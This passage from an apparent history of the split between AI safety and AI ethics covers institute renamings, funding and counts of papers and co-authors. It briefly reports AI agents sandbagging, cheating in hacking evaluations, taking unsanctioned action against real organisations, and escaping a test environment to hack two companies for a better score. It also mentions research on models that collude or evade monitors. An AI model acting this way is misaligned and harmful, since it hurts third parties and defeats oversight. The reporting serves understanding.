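Early results were fairly reassuring about what models could do, but the pace of improvement was rather worrying. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reported that models often gave users about the same information as web searches. Unlike a search engine, models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might set a novice back. However, on 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models tested had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

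Low scores are hard to interpret because a model may lack a skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute found in 2026 that giving AI agents more computing power changed both their measured abilities and how fast those abilities seemed to be growing. It also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model might even recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which the institute now studies as "sandbagging". This possibility is close to Bostrom's old warning about machines that behave well until nobody can stop them.

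The same methods can also measure bias. In 2024 the institute described imaginary teenagers to a language model and asked it for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents the figure was 13%, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The same staff had evaluated a model's effect on people's lives and got a clear numerical result, so the need for measurement did not force a government institute to leave bias out.

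### Public and private money after 2020

The UK AI Safety Institute grew quickly. By its own account, it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. According to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), it had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. In June 2025, four months after the institute changed its name, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government had set aside another £240 million for it.

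In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals offering $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million contribution under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The first deadline was 26 May, four days before the extinction statement, so applicants in that round cannot have been responding to it.

Parts of the call would have been familiar to alignment researchers. NSF wanted protection against systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", and suggested reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that tests had missed. Applicants had to define in plain English what they meant by safety, list the conditions under which it would hold, and provide evidence for it. Research that only made a system more accurate did not qualify, nor did research on securing systems against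 adversaries, which NSF treated as a separate subject.

That autumn, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles, power systems or machines that learn by trial and error. One team planned to stress-test self-driving car software with rare but realistic situations, and another planned to supervise robots and intervene when they acted unsafely. Only two of the project summaries focused on generative AI. One of these two projects, at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, aimed to prevent discrimination as well as align systems with human values.

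As in 2015, a donor worried about advanced AI paid largely for reliability research that had other uses. This may reflect who applied, since far more American engineers worked on robots than on superintelligence. The programme also required a broad description of safety that suited these engineers' methods.

Some later calls for proposals were much more specific about misbehaving models. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to give about $40 million within five months, nearly six times the total for the 2015 programme. The UK government announced that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants could be up to £1 million. The institute lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the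 Canadian and Australian safety institutes among the project's other supporters.

The clearest gains therefore went to questions about hacking, biological and chemical misuse, the strength of safeguards, and ways to align or restrain AI systems. The institute's original plan included bias, but the institute had no grant programme of this size for it.

### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, promised that its work "won't change". The two statements are consistent only if the institute had not been working on bias or had already stopped.

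The institute's 2023 founding document listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among its early priorities, and the study of career advice followed. But by May 2024 the institute described its tests of leading models as covering cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and safeguards. None of the 25 posts listed on its website from before the renaming mentions bias in its title or summary, although one mentions the career advice study in its text. The government seems to have formally ended a line of work that had already become very small. The formal end still matters because a researcher who wanted to revive the work would now have to argue against official policy.

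Kyle (2025) gave the government's reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the model abilities most relevant to national security had been improving for 18 months. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 for companies, a tiny fraction of the institute's budget.

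Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute objected to the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and security uses of AI. However, the 2023 plan had already said that the government institute would draw on defence and national security experts. Ian Hogarth, who chaired it before and after the change, said it had focused on security from the start.

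The new name came with some new work. A criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, began studying fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes. But the government was still concerned about loss of control. In his letter, Kyle warned about dangers "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. A month after the renaming, the UK AI Security Institute was hiring for teams on control and alignment. The May 2025 agenda included models that might sabotage research, collude with one another or evade the systems monitoring them, and later posts report experiments on several of these problems.

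Research on society also continued, in a different form. A new team would study overreliance on AI and labour market disruption. Other staff studied persuasion, chatbots' answers to voters, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A planned experiment would look for groups of people whom an AI can deceive especially easily. This is similar to research on fairness, which examines whether a system harms some groups more than others, but the institute could present it as research on a threat.

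The change also made "security" harder to define. In 2023 DSIT had used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, and "AI safety" to mean preventing almost any harm, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is safety research. The renamed institute used "security" for such tests, and for alignment too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* includes questions for applicants about how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that do not attempt them, which is an alignment problem.

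Hacking has since taken up more of the institute's published work, probably more because models became much better at it than because of the name. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The test was meant to measure misuse, but it produced a case of loss of control, and staff then had to study why the agents had exceeded their instructions.

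### New names and agreements in the United States

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 it reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said the agreements would "advance the science of AI safety". The institute and its British counterpart then tested a model from each company before release.

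By February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, there were unconfirmed reports of large staff cuts at NIST. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an AI safety advocacy group, defended the institute to Fortune (2025) mainly on grounds of national security, saying the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Safety advocates had therefore begun to use the language of security too, perhaps because they expected the new administration to listen to it.

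The next change was in the agreements that NIST sends to outside partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a *Wired* report, found that new instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The instructions also dropped work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling synthetic content, and asked members to reduce "ideological bias". The change therefore removed technical tasks as well as terms. But these agreements describe what NIST wants from its partners, and university researchers could continue the same work with other funding.

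In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. The centre would help industry develop voluntary standards and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. It would also test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and assess systems made by America's adversaries.

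Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie described this in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. He was largely right about dangerous-capability evaluations. In July 2026 the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The partners were still testing models together, but the choice of model fitted the new interest in foreign competition. The word "demonstrable" could matter more than the change of name, because a test can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, whereas losing control of a future system has, by definition, not happened yet.

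In May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its partners' consortium and required existing members to sign an amendment. The official reason was that the group now had broader aims, including innovation and the adoption of American AI. One of its six task groups is a restarted group on chemical and biological security.

Another task group, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", works with the intelligence agencies' research arm to make language models reliable enough for analysts. Its subjects include misinformation, although Trump's AI plan had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, as Brookings reported. Bias and misinformation could still be studied when the people they might harm were intelligence analysts.

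### The cancelled research grants

In April 2025 NSF began terminating research grants that no longer matched its priorities, citing work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation as examples. By the end of May it had terminated well over a thousand. Its officials argued that efforts to widen participation in science should be open to all Americans, and that research on combating misinformation could help the government suppress lawful speech. Sethuraman Panchanathan, the NSF director who had called AI safety "paramount" when he announced the 11 safety projects, resigned that April.

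These terminations are much stronger evidence that a change of framing can stop research than the renamings are. A laboratory can keep working as before when a government body changes its name, but losing a grant makes it hard to pay doctoral students. Some of the affected subjects, such as misinformation, were also part of AI ethics, and researchers who wanted federal money now had a reason to avoid both the subjects and the words used to describe them.

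The total is a poor measure of the effect on AI research in particular, however. Science education lost more money than any other area, and many of the grants had nothing to do with AI. NSF also requires every proposal to include a section on "broader impacts". A mathematician might use it to promise summer classes for girls, so a reviewer searching for projects on diversity could find a grant whose research was about something else. Terminations could also be reversed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California.

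The joint programme with Open Philanthropy offers a rough comparison. Its call is now archived, but NSF had planned only two rounds, so this does not show that the agency turned against safety. At least one of the programme's awards survived the change of priorities. GrantEngine, a website that republishes grant records, lists a project that runs until July 2027 and tests its methods on small autonomous cars. One project does not show how the others fared, and this one was an unlikely target because few people object politically to research on keeping cars on the track.

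### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

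The signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate from the first evening that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are approximate because they rely on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noted that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed.

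The pause letter of 2023 had demanded an immediate halt, but the signatories of the new letter wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were concerned that AI was starting to automate its own development while the companies were under intense pressure to compete. A company that slowed down alone might fall behind.

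The subject had become more urgent a week earlier, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its training in response. He later said companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities. The agents' behaviour closely resembles reward hacking, the problem that Amodei and his co-authors had illustrated ten years earlier with a robot that closes its eyes.

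An agreement to slow down would raise several technical questions. Inspectors would first have to know where the advanced chips were. Large data centres are easier to find than drones because they need a lot of electricity, but a company could divide its work among many smaller sites. Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run experiments.

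Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for forbidden training, and inspectors could recognise the training from any one of those chips, checking 300 at random would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it used only 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The hard part is recognising the training without revealing the company's secrets to the inspectors or a rival government.

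Counting chips would also miss improvements in software. As SiliconANGLE noted, OpenAI had said in April that its GPT-5.5 model had helped make the hardware it ran on generate text more than 20% faster. If a treaty limited a company to 100,000 chips, a 20% speedup across all its work would have the same effect as adding 20,000 more. Negotiators might therefore want to limit how much AI contributes to research, but they would need a way to measure that too.

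Research on all of these questions predates the letter. In their 2020 agenda, Critch and Krueger had already raised the question of whom to inspect. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep enough information about its training to show inspectors that the records matched. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a secret supply. Officials already had a reason to care where chips ended up, whether or not they worried about extinction, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

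The UK institute's founding document of 2023 had likewise proposed tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. The next year the institute paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their work, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes scores on simplified versions of that work. The problem had therefore been raised before the letter, though the letter's signatories believed that the tools needed to pace development did not yet exist. Even an accurate test of a model's research ability shows only what the model can do in a laboratory. Inspectors would also need to know how much research it was actually doing, and an agent improving its company's next model can look much like one fixing a customer's accounting software.

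## What counts of papers and co-authors show (2018 to 2026)

Researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A count limited to the three leading machine-learning conferences could come to as few as 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, just under 1% of those accepted.

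Counts of papers and co-authors are the most direct way to check whether framings changed what researchers studied. But anyone who counts safety papers has to decide what safety is, and the framings define it differently.

### What counts as a safety paper

ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes research on bias because ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that a system's makers do not intend anything illegal or widely condemned. A bank presumably does not want its credit-scoring software to discriminate by race, so discrimination is a side effect, and research on preventing it is safety research. The definition also covers robustness, alignment, monitoring, control and explanations of a system's decisions. ETO's *The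 state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety papers.

The definition leaves out some work that many people would include. ETO excludes research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count. It also excludes most research on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and papers about indirect effects, such as how widespread AI might destabilise governments. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines its subject more briefly, as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems".

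To classify millions of articles, ETO's staff labelled a sample by hand and used it to test simple rules, many based on keywords. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, applied them to a much larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on the results. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes picks out irrelevant articles, and describes its totals as estimates.

The conference figures come from a count made in 2026 of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, or general capabilities. Here a paper on discrimination in credit scoring would go under ethics and fairness. The results for safety were:

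| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

ETO's 2% for the years up to 2023 and the conference count's 4.2% for 2024 don't form a single trend, because they measure different things. Joining them would suggest that safety's share roughly doubled, when at these conferences it nearly tripled in a year. ETO includes fairness and covers English-language articles from all over the world, many of them in minor journals, while the conference count excludes fairness and covers three selective conferences. Even with the same definition, the shares could differ because researchers at leading conferences take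 up new subjects sooner.

ETO's own totals cannot be joined into a single series either. Its figures for 2018 to 2023 imply about 13,500 articles with an American author (30% of 45,000). ETO's *AI safety* gives only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, although it reports that American output grew by 66% over those years. Replacing 2018 with 2024, a more productive year, should have raised the total, so the fall must come from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO revised its database between the two counts. The 11,829 articles were 21% of the new worldwide total, so that total must be about 56,000.

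In the newer figures, the broad kind of safety research grew fastest in China and India. Articles with Chinese authors increased by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and those with Indian authors by 1,481%, though India started from a low base. The pause letter, the extinction statement and the arguments over bias were mostly American and British, so much of the growth in ETO's count probably reflects the worldwide expansion of AI research. That research needs robust and accurate systems regardless of advocacy.

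The conference count is better suited to the question of framings, because its meaning of safety is closer to what the campaigners of 2023 meant. It also agrees well with Silva's count of ten conferences, which put safety at 6.4% of papers in 2025. This agreement makes a gross error in either count less likely, though it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both counts relied on language models to read titles and abstracts, and the conferences probably overlap.

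The size of the increase is less certain because it depends on the starting year. Safety's share grew about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. From 2020 to 2026, it grew about 12-fold.

### Growth outside the funded organisations

A few donors supported much of the early work on AI safety, so they might also have paid for the boom. To test this, the conference count included a search of each safety paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement rather than a passing mention.

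In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, excluding 45 papers whose full text was unavailable. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, but the number without one grew from 4 to 804, which was about 85% of the total increase.

This figure is too high because the search missed some links. It could find only organisations on the list, and it may have missed acknowledgements deep in appendices. The people who ran it estimated that they had missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would lower the 85% to about 83%. Listed organisations and funders would account for even half of the growth only if the search had missed more than two-thirds of the papers linked to them in 2026. That seems unlikely, especially as the list included the large AI companies. Since 2019, Google DeepMind staff have contributed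 to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51.

Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. They thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, in 10 papers and the Future of Life Institute in 8. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation.

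Most of the recent growth thus came from people whom the safety funders were not visibly paying. The funders may still have influenced them indirectly. A professor with an ordinary government grant may have chosen a problem that a funded researcher had defined years earlier, or may supervise a student who arrived with a reading list from a campus group. Acknowledgements would not show this kind of influence. The figures are, however, evidence against the claim that a few worried donors created the field by funding it. If all of them had stopped in 2025, most of the papers of 2026 would probably still have appeared.

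Why the outsiders took up safety research is less clear. Safety's share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when conferences began to accept papers that people could have started after both the release of ChatGPT and the warnings of extinction, so the timing fits either explanation. The subjects of the papers are somewhat more informative than the timing.

### Jailbreaks, interpretability and nine papers on control

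Until 2022 the largest group of safety papers at the three conferences dealt with adversarial robustness, which means making a model resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. A typical attack changes a few pixels in a photograph so that a program mistakes a panda for an ape. In 2023 interpretability overtook it. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and work on scheming and deception had barely existed at these conferences before then. The totals for 2019 to 2026 mostly reflect recent research, because 91% of the papers date from 2024 or later:

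| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Seven other subjects | 116 | 5% |

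Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards make up a third of the papers. All three concern how people try to make a model misbehave and how to stop them. A company with a chatbot needs this research regardless of anyone's views on extinction, and a student can do it with a laptop and access to a model. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, control and biological risk (three papers), which are closely associated with fears of catastrophe, together make up only 4%. This suggests that the arrival of chatbots did more than warnings of catastrophe to determine which subjects researchers published on.

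The evidence is far from conclusive, though. People who fear extinction also want work on interpretability and scalable oversight, which are much larger research areas. They also publish much of their work as preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, none of which appear in the count, so an active research programme could barely show up in it.

In this list, "control" presumably refers to a recent research programme on restraining systems that may be trying to get around their operators, and it covers only nine papers (0.4%). Somebody who wants to know how much research there is on keeping AI under human control would surely also count scalable oversight and monitoring, which brings the total to 226 papers (10%). Adding safeguards brings it to 425 (18%). The share therefore depends on which labels one counts, even if everyone agrees on how each paper is labelled.

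Classifiers disagree about papers too. Silva's put only 28 papers under control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risks. The conference count has 101 out of a similar total, a share more than three times as high. It covers an extra year, which explains some of the gap because these subjects are new. Counts for small categories also depend heavily on the instructions given to the language model, so a trend based on a few dozen papers could disappear with different instructions.

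### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller used a network of co-authors to try to find out whether the framings divided researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including two on AI ethics. They kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then had a language model discard any whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

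Each paper was also classified by its keywords. A paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so 1 means purely safety and 0 means purely ethics. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

The keywords reflect a view of where safety ends and ethics begins, and they split research on human control in two before anyone looks at who wrote it. "Loss of control", "corrigibility" and "scalable oversight" are on the safety list, while "meaningful human control" and "human-in-the-loop" are on the ethics list. A Delft paper applying the theory of meaningful human control to driverless shuttles would therefore count as ethics, and a paper on supervising a language model too capable for people to check would count as safety.

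Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people. They reported that 83.1% of links joined authors from the same side. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

These three percentages determine the share of each type of link. If 83.1% of links stay within a group, 16.9% cross between groups. For every crossing link there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links between two safety authors, so those links make up about 47% of the total (2.77 × 16.9%). For ethics the ratio is 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14, so links between two ethics authors make up about 36%. The three shares add up to 100%, as they should if the network has exactly two groups.

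If people chose co-authors without regard to the border between safety and ethics, about 49% of links would join a safety author to an ethics author. Each link has two ends, and safety authors are at 55% of them (47% plus half of 17%), so random pairing would produce a mixed link with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45.

| Link between | Reported network | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 47% | 31% |
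| Two ethics authors | 36% | 20% |
| One of each | 17% | 49% |

Collaborations between the two groups are therefore about a third as common as they would be by chance.

However, 51% of the 4,564 authors were "mixed", while 27% had written purely about safety and 22% purely about ethics. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they dealt with the mixed authors when they calculated homophily.

Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to one side, perhaps whichever supplied more of the author's keywords. The percentages fit a network with two groups, so the mixed authors cannot have been a third. They cannot have been left out either, because all of the 17% must involve mixed authors. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, it would contain keywords from at least one list, and those keywords would count towards both authors, so at least one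 of them would no longer be pure.

If so, their statement that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is too strong, because some of those authors had written about both. A person whose keywords were 55% safety and 45% ethics may have been placed in the safety group, and every paper they wrote with safety colleagues would then count as evidence of separation. One could equally say from the same data that half of the people who publish regularly on these subjects have touched on both.

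Another problem is that authors get their labels from the same papers that link them. Suppose two people write one paper together, and each writes another with other colleagues. A coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, so nobody prefers either side. If the joint paper is about safety, each author has a 50% chance that their other paper is too. If it isn't, the author has one paper on each topic, and another coin toss decides the label. Each author therefore has a 75% chance of the safety label, and the two labels match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

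Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels to find a baseline. Doing that in this example would give 50%, so the remaining 12.5 points would look like a preference for one's own side even though there is none. The actual gap is much larger, and some of it surely reflects a real preference, but nobody can tell how much without labelling people another way. One option would be to classify each author by papers written without the co-author in question.

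Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors (about 46 people) were on 58.0% of these chains, which is why Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between the fields as extremely fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. For the top 5% of authors, it was 88.1%, against 86.4% with shuffled labels. These differences are statistically significant but small. A few very prolific people hold this network together, and they would be nearly as important for connecting any two groups of authors in it.

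Removing the 100 best-connected authors leaves no chains that run through the top 1%. The same happens when the labels are shuffled, so this result is not specific to safety and ethics.

Distances in the network point to a real but modest separation between safety and ethics authors. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors are less likely to be this close to each other than to safety authors. The idea of two tight camps therefore fits safety better than ethics. Ethics authors may be more scattered because their research draws on law, philosophy and social science as well as computing.

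The most serious gap for a history of the dispute is that all of these figures pool six years. Roytburg and Miller give the number of papers for each year, which rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but do not give homophily for each year. We therefore cannot tell whether collaboration between the two communities fell after the pause letter of March 2023 or was already just as rare in 2020. A fall after the letter would be evidence that the quarrel over extinction drove researchers apart. If collaboration was just as rare in 2020, the separation is older than the quarrel, as Bender maintained.

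Safety researchers do not seem to avoid outsiders in general. *What holds AI safety together*, by two doctoral students in social science, maps the co-author network of 200 well-known safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected group. Universities, companies and non-profits worked with each other almost as readily as with institutions of their own type. Fewer than 10% of authors listed more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect others. These authors had often moved between a university and a company in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central to the network than elite universities.

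The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking them against expert reading lists, and asked readers to look for mistakes. One reader replied that 200 papers were too few, and that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from universities, which could make universities look more central than they are. A collection of papers that insiders consider classics will also tend to show a close-knit field, because it would miss the hundreds of recent papers by people with no visible link to a safety organisation.

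### What the two fields write about

Researchers can work on the same problems without writing papers together, so the subjects of their papers need a separate comparison. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed AI safety research in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found, rejecting any that did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation or that applied to only one narrow use.

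The most common concern in these papers was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or a blurred image that a classifier gets wrong. Lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its decisions, was second. "Undesirable behaviour", the category that contains corrigibility, was the least common of the eight types of risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research continues a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and software safe. They argued that presenting the field as a project to prevent extinction could put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

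The survey supports the claim about the research better than the claims about harm, because it classified papers and so cannot show whether the extinction framing had put anyone off. The search terms also influenced the result, much as the terms for "killer robots" brought articles about extinction into the study of American news. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noise and outliers. Peer-reviewed databases contain little of the work that appears first on web forums, where people talk about extinction more freely. The search ended on 1 November 2023, too early to include much research that began after that year's warnings.

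Still, the survey suggests that the extinction framing had not taken over technical research by 2023, because most of the researchers it covered were working on failures that an engineer could observe.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then combined the 383 papers with 1,397 others from 35 organisations, mostly safety laboratories and institutes, and from some individual researchers. They compared this set with all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. One of them read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and gave each up to three labels from lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. In a second round, the same person could use either list for any paper, to show where a paper from one field dealt with a risk from the other.

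Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers covered environmental damage, software that manages workers, or how people can challenge an automated decision in any depth. Attackers who tamper with a machine's reward signal, machines that improve themselves, and machines that collude appeared almost only in safety papers. The methods differed too. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers hardly ever did. Only safety researchers monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering.

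But the two fields overlapped substantially. Both worried about transparency, reproducibility, weak governance, data that change after training, and deliberate misuse. Both also tried to find out what people value and to build it into machines. They often wanted the same thing for different reasons. In ethics papers, an explanation of a model's decision helps to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers hope to use explanations to prevent the failure. If a bank's software refuses a loan, a good explanation would help both the customer and the bank's engineer, but the customer needs one short enough to use in a complaint.

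The safety and ethics literatures also seem to be getting closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so they measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 1 when the directions are identical. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper.

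This convergence is the opposite of what one would expect if the quarrels of 2020 to 2023 had driven the fields apart intellectually. But there are more mundane explanations for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers increasingly write with the help of AI, which may make all abstracts sound alike. Researchers in both fields also turned to language models, so papers with different aims now share much of their vocabulary. One could check this by measuring whether safety papers have grown more similar to unrelated papers on language models by the same amount.

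The way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled their ethics and safety collections probably exaggerates the differences between the two fields. Ethics papers had to appear at one of two conferences devoted to ethics, while most safety papers had to come from a selected institution. A fairness study presented at NeurIPS would therefore appear in neither collection unless it came from a listed laboratory and was classed as safety research. A safety paper from a university department with no connection to the listed organisations would also be missing, and most safety papers at the big conferences in 2026 seem to have been of that kind. They also deliberately excluded "sociotechnical" AI safety, which brings in social science and is probably where the fields overlap most.

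Roytburg and Miller avoided this problem by applying the same keywords to every conference, but then had to rely on those keywords to tell safety from ethics. To separate the effect of framing from that of venue, people from both fields would need to label papers from the same conferences for each year since 2018, without seeing the authors' names. Their labels would also show how many papers on human oversight belong to both fields.

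## Control as each framing defined it, and the technical work that followed

Each framing centred on different people who want control over a machine, such as a drone operator, a programmer trying to switch off an AI system, or a customer whose bank has turned down a loan. These people want to control different things at different moments, and researchers built largely separate bodies of technical work around them.

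### Authority over an attack

In the weapons framing, an operator or commander has control over a particular attack, and has to use that control before the weapon fires or while there is still time to stop the attack. They lose control when the weapon strikes something that nobody with enough time and information decided to strike.

Even in an ordinary air strike, it is hard to say who has this control. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military decisions, described a pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, people on the ground have already made most of the important judgments, including choosing the target, estimating the harm to civilians and picking the bombs. The pilot cannot see the compound, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, which then guide themselves. Calvert notes that Ekelhof concluded that armed forces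 distribute control among many people, some of whom have no direct link to the weapon. A rule that required only a person's approval at the moment of release would leave this pilot's job almost unchanged.

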